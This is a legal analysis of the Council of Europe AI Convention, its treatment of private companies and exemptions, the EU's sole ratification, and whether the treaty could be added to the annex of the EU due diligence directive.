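# The Council of Europe AI Convention and the annex to the EU due diligence directive

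## The AI treaty and the EU due diligence directive

The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (AI Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. States that join it commit to keeping the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, also from 2024, requires the largest companies to look for certain harms in their own business and among their suppliers, and to act on what they find. An annex to the directive defines these harms through a list of rights, prohibitions and treaties, which does not include the AI Convention. Adding it could give a treaty written for governments some influence over companies, including those that build AI.

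### The Council of Europe and its treaty

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, though it is often confused with two EU institutions, the European Council and the Council of the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU members, as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It was founded in 1949 to uphold human rights throughout the continent, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which is tied to membership of the organisation. Russia ceased to be a party to the convention six months after its exclusion from the Council in 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

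Once the EU passes a directive, every member state has to write it into national law. The Council of Europe, which has no power to legislate, drafts treaties that bind only those who choose to ratify them.

Work on the AI Convention began in 2019, when a Council of Europe committee started to examine whether a legal instrument on AI was feasible. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the treaty, a successor committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The negotiations included the 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member countries, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, with 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as observers. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2024) announced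 ten signatories that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU.

The treaty has 36 articles in eight chapters. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce its text.

| Chapter | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–3 | Purpose, definition of an AI system, scope |
| II. General obligations | 4–5 | Protection of human rights; integrity of democratic processes and respect for the rule of law |
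| III. Principles | 6–13 | Dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, safe innovation |
| IV. Remedies | 14–15 | Documentation, complaints, procedural safeguards, notice that one is dealing with an AI system |
| V. Risks and adverse impacts | 16 | Risk and impact management, including whether to ban certain uses |
| VI. Implementation | 17–22 | Non-discrimination, children and persons with disabilities, public consultation, digital skills |
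| VII. Follow-up and co-operation | 23–26 | Conference of the Parties, reporting, international co-operation |
| VIII. Final clauses | 27–36 | Entry into force, accession, reservations and similar matters |

Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end. According to the treaty's Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party may meet such a duty with new or existing laws, and administrative measures or non-binding guidance can be enough. The report, which is an aid to reading the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation of it, also states that the drafters aimed to make existing obligations apply to AI and did not intend to create any new human rights.

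Article 16 is the part of the treaty that most resembles corporate due diligence. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider the severity and probability of impacts, apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, though it does not have to impose one.

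The treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement. It applies in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, while a looser duty to "address risks and impacts" covers other private actors. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

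Supervision under the treaty is light. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, but the treaty does not provide for fines or set up a court. When the United Kingdom signed, Computer Weekly reported commentators' complaints that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes.

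### Signatures and ratifications

A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. It accepts the obligations when it ratifies, but they do not apply until the treaty enters into force. The AI Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

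As of early December 2026, the EU was the only signatory reported to have ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, the EU's ratification and no date of entry into force. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published in September, also counts 21 signatures and describes the EU as the first party.

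The 21 signatories are 15 member states of the Council of Europe, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. No EU member state has signed in its own name. In a brochure on the treaty, the Council of Europe counts all G7 members among the signatories, which is right only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy.

The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty requires but not towards the three that must come from member states. The treaty therefore needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Even if all four came before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. Until it enters into force, its obligations do not apply to anyone, including the EU.

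Some web pages report ratifications that had not happened. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, states that countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it. *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (2026), dated 7 March 2026, describes the treaty as reaching "a critical mass of ratifications", although it had none on that date.

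### What the directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. For example, a clothing company would check its suppliers for forced labour. If it found a high risk at a spinning mill, it would press the mill to change, and suspend its orders if nothing else worked. It would also compensate the workers if it had contributed to the harm.

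A company searches for harms in two stages. It first surveys its business, using reasonably available information, to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then examines those areas in depth. If it cannot deal with every harm at once, it may address the most severe and most likely ones first, and it cannot be penalised merely for not having addressed a less significant one. Its other duties include consulting the people affected, running a complaints procedure and reporting publicly. At least every five years, it must also reassess whether its measures work, and it must do so sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that new risks have arisen.

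These duties cover the company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". On the supply side, the chain includes the design and development of a product as well as its raw materials. On the sales side, it includes only business partners who distribute, transport or store the product for the company. Customers who only use the product are not part of the chain.

The EU postponed the directive in April 2025 and cut it back in an amendment of 24 February 2026. It now applies to a company formed in the EU only if the company has more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above EUR 1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and EUR 450 million. It applies to a company from outside the EU if its turnover within the Union is above EUR 1.5 billion, regardless of how many employees it has. The directive also covers the parent company of a group that reaches these figures,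 and it sets lower thresholds for some franchising and licensing businesses. In every case, the company or group must meet the conditions for two consecutive years.

None of these tests depends on what a company makes or how dangerous its products might be. The directive would normally not cover an independent European AI developer with 800 employees, however capable its models were, and it would normally cover an American developer only if its European sales were large enough.

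Companies must comply from 26 July 2029. Each member state must appoint at least one supervisory authority that can investigate companies, order them to stop an infringement and fine them. An authority can also take interim measures if there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm. Anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can report it to an authority, which must assess the report.

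The amendment set the maximum fine at 3% of net worldwide turnover. If a parent company is in scope because of its group, the turnover of the whole group counts. A company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion would risk a fine of at most EUR 300 million. The original text required a maximum of at least 5%.

The 2026 amendment also removed the EU-wide civil liability rule, which could have required a company that failed in its duty to prevent or end a harm to pay damages to the victims in any member state. Whether victims can sue now depends on national law. The directive still guarantees them full compensation and at least five years to bring a claim, and requires that courts be able to order the company to disclose evidence, but only where national law makes the company liable.

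### The annex

The annex has two parts. Part I deals mainly with human rights, and its first section lists 16 numbered rights and prohibitions, each with a reference to the treaty it comes from. The list begins with the right to life and includes the ban on torture, protection against unlawful interference with privacy, fair conditions of work, and prohibitions of child labour and forced labour. The last two points, on environmental damage and on people's rights to land and resources, also serve the environmental side of the directive.

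The second section of Part I lists the two United Nations covenants of 1966, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, as well as the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the fundamental conventions of the International Labour Organization. Part II contains prohibitions and obligations from environmental treaties on subjects such as endangered species, mercury and hazardous waste. No item in either part concerns AI.

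Abuse of one of the 16 numbered items can count directly as an "adverse human rights impact", the directive's term for the harm to people that a company must look for. Abuse of a right that appears only in one of the treaties in the second section can also count, but only if the right passes a further legal test, which includes whether a company is able to abuse it. The AI Convention is framed as a human rights treaty, so it would fit most naturally in the second section. This is an inference from the annex's layout, as no one appears to have published a proposal to add the convention.

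The annex also limits what the directive can do about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI contributes to mass death or to very large, hard-to-reverse harm to a society. One example would be a model that helped someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. Neither the directive nor the treaty defines such a risk. The directive's definition of a "severe adverse impact" fits rather well, because it depends on factors such as harm to human life, the number of people affected and whether the damage is irreversible. But an impact, however severe, counts as "adverse" only if it falls under the annex.

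Could the EU lawfully add the AI Convention to the list, and by what procedure? If it did, would companies have to do anything about catastrophic risk that the directive and other EU laws do not already require?

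## How the treaty deals with private companies

The AI Convention places no duties directly on companies. Its substantive rules, in Chapters II to VI, bind "each Party", meaning a state or the EU once it has joined. A company has to follow those rules only to the extent that a party has put them into domestic or EU law, or into a contract. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, calls this indirect regulation and contrasts it with the AI Act, which directly binds providers and deployers of AI systems. The European Convention on Human Rights works similarly. Its court can find that a state failed to protect someone from a company, but it cannot rule against the company.

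Article 3, which sets the treaty's scope, determines how much a party must do about companies. Negotiators fought over it until the last days of the talks.

### What Article 3(1) requires

The treaty covers activities in the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3(1) divides these activities by who carries them out.

Under point (a) of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the treaty to the activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines a public authority as any public body at any level, down to a municipality, or a private person who exercises official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegates its responsibilities to the company or directs it to act. The report gives the examples of companies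 working under contract with a public authority and companies providing public services, and it also mentions procurement.

Stoyanova matches point (a) to the general international law of state responsibility. Under that law, a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for anyone acting on its instructions or under its control. A state therefore keeps its obligations when it outsources a task. But the treaty, its Explanatory Report and the general rules use different terms, and Stoyanova expects disputes over what "acting on behalf" of an authority means.

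Point (b) deals with all other private actors, which includes most companies that develop or sell AI. Here a party has to "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can do so in either of two ways:

- by applying the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, or
- by taking "other appropriate measures".

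The party must declare its choice when it signs the treaty or deposits its ratification, and it can amend the declaration at any time. Whatever it chooses, it may not use point (b) to limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

No party can leave companies out altogether. The Icelandic politician Ævarsdóttir examined the draft for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2024), she pointed out that the only reservation the treaty permits concerns federal states. A party must therefore at least take "other appropriate measures".

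### Why voluntary measures can be enough

Point (b) is binding, but a government can meet it without passing a law. According to the Explanatory Report, point (b) refers to the treaty's object and purpose and so brings in the Article 1 duty to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". A government that merely acknowledges a risk has not addressed it. But legislation is only one of the means Article 1 lists, and the Explanatory Report concludes that parties may also use "administrative and voluntary measures". It also mentions industry agreements that support self-regulation.

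A government might persuade its five largest AI companies to sign a code on testing for discrimination, and describe the code in its report to the Conference of the Parties. A company that later abandoned the code would not breach the treaty, because the treaty places no obligations on it. The government's own measures must be appropriate and reflect how severe and probable the harm is, so it might be in breach if the code was so weak that serious risks went unaddressed. Even then, the conference could only make recommendations.

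Applying Chapters II to VI to companies may not be much stricter than taking other measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options, and most of the duties in those chapters leave the party a similar choice of measures. The options probably differ in coverage. A party that applies the chapters to companies must be able to point to a measure on each subject in them, such as complaints, documentation and testing before first use, while a party that takes other measures has more freedom to choose which subjects to cover.

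### Norway, Ukraine and the EU

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations on private actors from three of the 21 signatories. The other 18 do not have to make one until they ratify.

Norway declared on the day it signed that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to private actors. Its one-sentence declaration does not name the laws it will use to do this. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it chose "other appropriate measures" instead. Its declaration does not describe these measures, so Ukrainian companies cannot tell from it what to expect.

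The EU's declaration, made when it ratified in May 2026, is longer and harder to classify. Formally, the EU chose the same option as Norway by undertaking to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. But it will do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and only for companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. The EU added that other relevant EU law may also apply and contribute.

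The treaty covers an AI system from its design onwards, but the declaration lists only marketing, supply and use. One consequence, which the declaration does not spell out, is that a company that built a system in Lyon and offered it only in Brazil would seem to fall outside the EU's undertaking. It is debatable whether the EU may narrow its duty in this way, because the treaty does not allow reservations on the point. According to the database, no other signatory has objected.

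The other consequence is that the EU could cite the due diligence directive, with its annex unchanged, as one of the laws that help apply the treaty to companies, because the directive is EU law and applies to some companies that supply or use AI. This is an inference from the declaration's last sentence, which does not mention the directive.

### How the clause came about

Four Council of Europe drafts of the treaty are public: the *Zero Draft* (2022), the *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), and a further draft published in December 2023. Their scope provisions compare with the final text as follows.

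| Version | Private companies | National security and defence | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Included, with extra duties for the public sector | Defence outside the treaty | Included |
| January 2023 | Included, with a separate chapter on public authorities | Defence outside the treaty | No exemption |
| July 2023 | No distinction between public and private | No exemption in the scope article | Exempt, unless tests or other uses could interfere with rights |
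| December 2023 | Three options, two with a weaker duty for companies | Four options on national security; proposal to exempt defence | Exempt in two options, with the same exception; left to domestic law in the third |
| Final text, May 2024 | Weaker duty, with a choice of means | Parties may leave out national security; defence outside the treaty | Exempt only before a system becomes available for use, with a similar exception |

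The first two drafts applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which introduced the 2022 draft to the public, describes its rules as limited to the public sector, but Article 4 of the draft contradicts that. Stoyanova somewhat overstates the reach of these early drafts in describing them as regulating private actors directly. They did define AI "providers" and "users", terms that disappeared in July 2023. But the 2022 draft required the parties to impose duties on these actors, so even the most ambitious version of the treaty would have needed national law to bind a company.

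Most of what states said about the treaty's treatment of private companies remains confidential. The drafting group met behind closed doors, and the committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible. An exception is the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document that Statewatch published. In it, Japan calls the scope "unclear and too broad". Switzerland asks for a distinction between the responsibilities of public and private actors, with specific requirements for government where appropriate. The Council of Europe's own commission against racism objects that the stricter rules apply only to the public sector, arguing that discrimination by companies is no less frequent or damaging.

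Evidence of each side's position in the final months comes mainly from the press, law firms and observers, whose accounts largely agree. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the talks stalled at a plenary meeting on 23–26 January 2024. The United States wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government requested it. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom supported this, and all five countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. (Akin Gump counts all five as observers, but the United Kingdom is a member of the Council of Europe.) The EU pushed for an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a government objected.

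The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, first sought to cover both the public and private sectors by default. According to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, it then offered a time-limited opt-out from certain obligations. Ævarsdóttir describes another version of the opt-out, under which a state would have had to meet strict conditions and still address the risks from companies. She preferred full coverage but would have accepted this version.

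The final clause follows neither model, because it has no default and each party must say what it will do about private companies. Ævarsdóttir calls the clause "à la carte" and reports that the drafting group introduced it at the very end, without meaningful discussion in the plenary. In return, the negotiators added Article 24, which requires each party to report what it has done about both companies and public authorities.

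### Objections and replies

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) welcomed the treaty but regretted that companies would face weaker rules than public authorities. The draft opinion in Ævarsdóttir's report gives the reasons. Private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, so a weaker rule for them creates "a significant loophole". Companies and citizens also cannot predict what the treaty will require in a given country until that country makes its declaration, which it can later change. The draft opinion also cites case law of the European Court of Human Rights that already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors.

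This last objection somewhat weakens the case for a loophole. If states already have such duties, point (b) does not release them, because it forbids a party to derogate from its existing obligations. Critics could answer that a country outside the Council of Europe, such as the United States, is not subject to that court's case law. The strength of the AI treaty matters more for such a country.

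Civil society groups wrote in a March 2024 open letter that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check". AlgorithmWatch had also warned that the interests of technology companies might prevail. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argued that limiting the treaty to public bodies would contradict the negotiators' mandate to write a cross-sector one. Both the letter and the supervisor's statement came before the final compromise and were partly responses to proposals that would have excluded companies entirely. The network of European human rights institutions criticised the finished text, saying that its separate approach to the private sector, which allows for non-binding regulation, leaves "an important protection gap".

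In April 2024 Amnesty International asked for a treaty closer to the EU directive. According to Ævarsdóttir, its submission called for human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system and for the treaty to cover all private actors. Article 16 of the final text deals with risk management by states, but the treaty does not require companies to carry out due diligence.

Defenders of the compromise replied that the treaty does reach companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, a political science blog article, makes this argument and treats the two options as different ways to comply with the same principles. A statement quoted in CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty* praises the text for striking "the right regulatory balance" after input from governments, experts, industry and civil society. Global Partners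 Digital had observed the talks and campaigned for equal coverage. Its *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) calls the result "undoubtedly better" than leaving companies out, but still unsatisfactory because "other appropriate measures" could mean anything from a non-binding code to self-regulation.

The more practical defence of the compromise was that the treaty needed the countries where the leading AI companies are based. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* notes that the treaty would lose power and reach without the signatures of the United States, Canada and Japan. By this measure the compromise has partly worked, because all five countries that had threatened to stay away have signed. None has ratified the treaty or declared how it will deal with companies, however, and the weaker clause is now part of the treaty even if they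 never join.

The Explanatory Report says that parties which begin with other measures should develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves. Ævarsdóttir expected reporting and peer pressure to bring this about, and wanted every Council of Europe member state to choose full application. Of the two that have made declarations so far, Norway and Ukraine, only Norway chose it.

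### National security, defence and research

Article 3 also wholly or partly excludes three kinds of activity from the treaty, whether companies or governments carry them out.

Each party can decide whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Explanatory Report, this holds whatever kind of entity carries them out, so a company that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service can fall outside the treaty along with the service. The treaty still covers ordinary police work where national security is not at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

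The final wording is looser than most of the options considered in December 2023. Three of the four options referred to "essential" national security interests and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The adopted text drops "essential" and replaces the condition with an "understanding" that parties will respect international law and their own democratic institutions. According to the Explanatory Report, any interference with human rights must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. However, those requirements come from other human rights treaties and would apply without this one.

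The treaty excludes "matters relating to national defence" without conditions. The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit, and they note that other international law continues to apply to military AI. In 2022, Japan asked whether anyone could separate military from civilian purposes while a system was still being designed, since most AI can serve both. The final text leaves this unresolved for defence, though the Explanatory Report addresses mixed uses in connection with national security.

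During the talks, Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a civil society statement against exempting national security or defence. Ævarsdóttir was willing to compromise on companies but not on national security. She argued that human rights law already deals with national security by allowing restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that the Council of Europe's amended data protection convention covers security services on similar terms. Her report proposed rewriting the security exemption along these lines and deleting the separate one for defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exemptions unchanged.

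The research exemption applies only while a system is "not yet made available for use", and it does not apply if testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An experiment on synthetic data would normally be exempt, but a trial of a recruitment tool on real applicants would not be, since it could lead to discrimination even if the tool never went on sale.

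The final text's exemption for research is narrower than that in the draft of July 2023, which covered research on any AI system, including those already in use. The exemption is also largely temporary, because once developers make systems available, the systems should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development", according to the Explanatory Report. The parties should still exchange information, where appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

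### Three companies

Suppose that the treaty is in force, and that three companies operate in places that have joined it.

The first company runs a system that decides, on behalf of a ministry, who receives welfare benefits. The Explanatory Report lists the distribution of benefits among the uses of AI that could affect human rights. Because the company performs a public task under contract, point (a) applies, and the state must meet all the obligations in Chapters II to VI. For example, it must ensure that people who lose their benefits can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to a competent authority. If the system wrongly cuts off people's benefits, the state is responsible under the treaty, while the company is responsible only under its contract and applicable national law. If the company sold the same software to a private insurer, that part of its business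 would come under point (b).

The second company, which sells a chatbot to the public, falls under point (b), and its duties depend on where it sells. Article 15 requires parties to seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Norway has undertaken to apply that rule to companies, so it needs some measure to do so. Ukraine could rely on an industry code, which the company might be free to ignore. In the EU, the company's duty depends on the AI Act. A user harmed by the chatbot cannot sue the company under the treaty in any of these places, but may have a claim under national or EU law.

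The third company has trained a powerful model that it has not released, and its staff use the model to write software and run experiments. This is the hardest case, and it matters for catastrophic risk because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. The treaty does not define "made available for use". The Explanatory Report lists "making the systems available for use" beside "supply" among the stages in the life of an AI system, which suggests that the phrase means providing the system to others. On that reading, the model is not yet available, and research on it is exempt. But a company that gives a model to thousands of its own employees has arguably made it available.

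Either way, the exemption covers only research and development regarding the unreleased system. If the company uses the model to screen job applicants, it is making decisions about people, and it is hard to see how that counts as research. If the company uses the model to help design its successor, it is doing research on another unreleased system, and the exemption could apply again. The treaty covers tests that could interfere with human rights even when they are part of research. These might include letting the model act on the open internet, where it could get into other people's accounts.

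Even where the exemption does not apply, the company comes under point (b), and the state still chooses how to address the risks. It could require the company to report its internal use to a regulator, or accept a voluntary promise to test the model carefully. The EU's declaration mentions companies "using" AI systems in the Union, which could include internal use. But the EU has undertaken to apply the treaty to these companies through the AI Act, so the company's duties depend on whether the Act covers a model that only its own staff can use.

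## Why the EU is a party and its member states are not

The EU ratified the AI Convention in its own name, and none of its 27 member states has signed it. The EU arranged this deliberately. In its view, EU law already covers so much of the treaty's subject that member states no longer have the power to join on their own, although they will have to comply once the treaty is in force. This matters for the annex because the due diligence directive lets the Commission add a treaty by delegated act (a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law) only if all member states have ratified it.

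### From signature to entry into force

The EU joined the convention in three steps: signature, conclusion and ratification. Conclusion is the EU's internal decision to be bound. Ratification is the external step that follows, in which the EU deposits a document with the Council of Europe. Similarly, a country's parliament approves a treaty before its government submits the paperwork.

The European Commission negotiates treaties and proposes decisions on them. The Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, takes those decisions. (From here on, "the Council" means this body, and the Council of Europe keeps its full name.) As the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains, the Council could conclude this treaty by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto. The Council also needed the European Parliament's consent, because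 the treaty covers a field where the two legislate together. Parliament can accept or refuse a treaty but cannot amend it.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2024 | The Council authorises signature | 24 member states in favour, 3 abstentions |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs in Vilnius | – |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes conclusion | – |
| 27 January 2026 | Two parliamentary committees recommend consent | 77 to 19, with 8 abstentions |
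| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents | 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the treaty | – |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies in Chișinău | – |

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU, Eunews reported. Parliament's summary of the March vote lists the protection of children from manipulative chatbots as one benefit of the treaty. José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the two members who steered the file, argued more broadly in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) that joining would anchor the AI Act in a binding international framework. They also described the treaty as a baseline and said EU law already set a higher and more detailed level of protection. Parliament therefore consented without expecting the treaty to force the EU to rewrite its laws.

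The last step, entry into force, depends on other countries. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second to ratify on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's list of 23 October shows only the EU because it predates this ratification. The treaty needs three more ratifications. Bosnia and Herzegovina is a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least two of the three must come from other member states. The Council of Europe had listed no further ratifications by 9 November.

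### Why only the EU could join

In EU law, "competence" means the legal power to act. Only the EU has competence over a few subjects, such as customs duties, while it shares competence with the member states over most others, including the internal market. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, does not list AI among the exclusive subjects. But under Article 3(2), the EU also gains exclusive competence to conclude an international agreement if doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

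The rule goes back to a 1971 judgment on road transport, usually known as ERTA. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that once the Community had adopted common rules, member states could no longer take on international obligations that affected those rules. The AI Act exists largely to prevent differences between member states' rules on AI, and such differences could arise if France joined the AI Convention by itself. The Conference of the Parties might recommend a duty, broader than the one in the AI Act, to tell people when they are talking to a machine. If France changed its law to follow the recommendation, a chatbot company would face one rule in France and another in Belgium.

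The Council of the European Union applied this rule in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), by which the EU concluded the treaty. In recital 5 of the preamble, the Council reasons that the treaty's scope and substantive provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the AI Act, which other EU laws complement. Concluding the treaty may therefore affect common EU rules, so the EU has exclusive competence and "only the Union should become a party".

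The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), on the signature, had made the stronger claim that the treaty's scope "coincides" with that of the AI Act and other relevant EU law. It noted that both the treaty and the AI Act cover public and private actors, exclude national security, defence and research, and take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) softened this claim with the phrase "to a large extent". It also named the other relevant laws, which cover discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising, product safety and liability for defective products.

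The claim that EU rules largely cover the treaty's subject matter is easier to defend than the claim that they cover all of it. The treaty calls for parties to protect democratic processes and to encourage digital skills in the whole population, and a law on selling and using AI systems covers such matters only in part. But the case law that the Commission cites requires only that EU rules already cover the area to a large extent.

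### The objections of Portugal and France

Three governments abstained when the Council of the European Union authorised the signature. Its notice of the result, *End of written procedure* (2024), does not name them, but it attaches statements by Portugal, France and the Commission.

Portugal welcomed the treaty but disputed the EU's exclusive competence. Its argument concerned national security, which the EU's founding treaties leave to each member state. Portugal pointed out that the AI Convention does not exclude the subject completely, because it presupposes that security activities will still respect international law and democratic institutions. In Portugal's view, the treaty therefore covers matters that the AI Act leaves out, and Article 3(2) cannot give the EU exclusive competence over those matters.

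The text before the ministers already answered Portugal in part by instructing the Commission not to discuss or take any position on national security in the Conference of the Parties. This limits the Commission, but it does not explain how the EU could have exclusive competence over a subject on which the Commission must stay silent. The better reply is probably that parties need not apply the treaty to national security at all, so the wording Portugal relied on adds little to the obligations states already have. Portugal asked for the EU to have 27 votes in the conference, not for a seat of its own.

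France was concerned with influence and did not object to exclusivity as such. It wanted the Commission to keep national governments fully informed and give them time to negotiate common positions. It also insisted on a fallback that the ministers had written into the decision in case the EU received too few votes.

The Commission made a separate complaint about Article 2 of the signing decision, which required it to "ensure the signing" of the treaty. It said that signing agreements of this kind was already its prerogative, citing a Court of Justice judgment of April 2024, and that the Council should not lay down provisions on it.

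In a further concession to governments, the Council stated in both decisions that the division of powers must be reassessed for any future AI agreement and any amendment to this treaty. For example, the EU would not automatically have the sole power to conclude a later protocol on military or police uses of AI.

### The Marrakesh and Istanbul precedents

The closest precedent for the EU's approach is the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, which makes it easier to produce and share books in formats that blind people can read. Member states disputed the Commission's view that the EU alone could conclude the treaty, and the Commission asked the Court of Justice for an opinion. A 2001 EU directive already allowed member states to make a copyright exception for people with disabilities. Because that exception was optional, some governments argued that they still had the power to make international commitments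 on the subject.

In Opinion 3/15 (2017), the Court held that the EU had exclusive competence to conclude the Marrakesh Treaty. Member states could choose whether to adopt the copyright exception only because the EU's copyright directive let them, and only within its limits. The treaty would make that optional exception compulsory, and so would affect common EU rules. The EU ratified the treaty in 2018 on behalf of all its members. When the United Kingdom left the EU, it had to ratify the treaty separately to remain a party.

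The European Commission cites Opinion 3/15 to support its position on the AI Convention, and the comparison is a good one. Under that opinion, a government cannot recover the power to join the convention merely by showing that the AI Act leaves it some choices. But the convention is broader than the Marrakesh Treaty, which deals with a narrow question of copyright. The convention extends to the courts, elections and public services, where EU law is less complete, so Portugal's argument would have had no equivalent in the Marrakesh case.

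The EU took a different approach to the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. Much of that treaty concerns criminal law, policing and victim support, areas where member states keep substantial powers. The agreement is therefore "mixed", meaning that the EU and its member states each join for the parts that fall within their own powers. Several governments refused to ratify, and for years the Council of the EU hesitated to act without them. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether the Council of the EU had to wait for all member states to agree.

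In Opinion 1/19 (2021), the Court of Justice held that the Council may wait for wider agreement among member states before concluding the Istanbul Convention, but may not require every member state's consent. The Council could conclude the treaty by qualified majority. The EU joined in June 2023, only for matters such as its own administration, judicial cooperation in criminal matters and asylum. Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had not ratified the treaty at that time. Latvia ratified it a few months later.

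The EU can be party to a treaty that its member states have not ratified. Under the Marrakesh model the EU ratifies for them, while under the Istanbul model each state decides for itself and some decline. The AI Convention follows the Marrakesh model. If it moved closer to the Istanbul model, a single reluctant parliament could keep the list of ratifications incomplete.

### How the treaty binds member states

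Article 216(2) TFEU provides that agreements concluded by the EU bind its institutions and its member states. The Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that such an agreement becomes part of EU law when it enters into force. Once the AI Convention enters into force, Germany, for example, will have to comply with it without having signed or ratified it.

Germany will owe this duty to the EU, though, not to the other parties. If a German ministry used AI in a way incompatible with the treaty, Norway could not hold Germany responsible, because Germany is not a party. Norway would have to raise the matter with the EU, for example in the Conference of the Parties. The Commission could then take Germany to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the Court could impose a financial penalty if Germany ignored its judgment. On paper, this makes the treaty more enforceable inside the EU than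 outside it, since the conference can only make recommendations.

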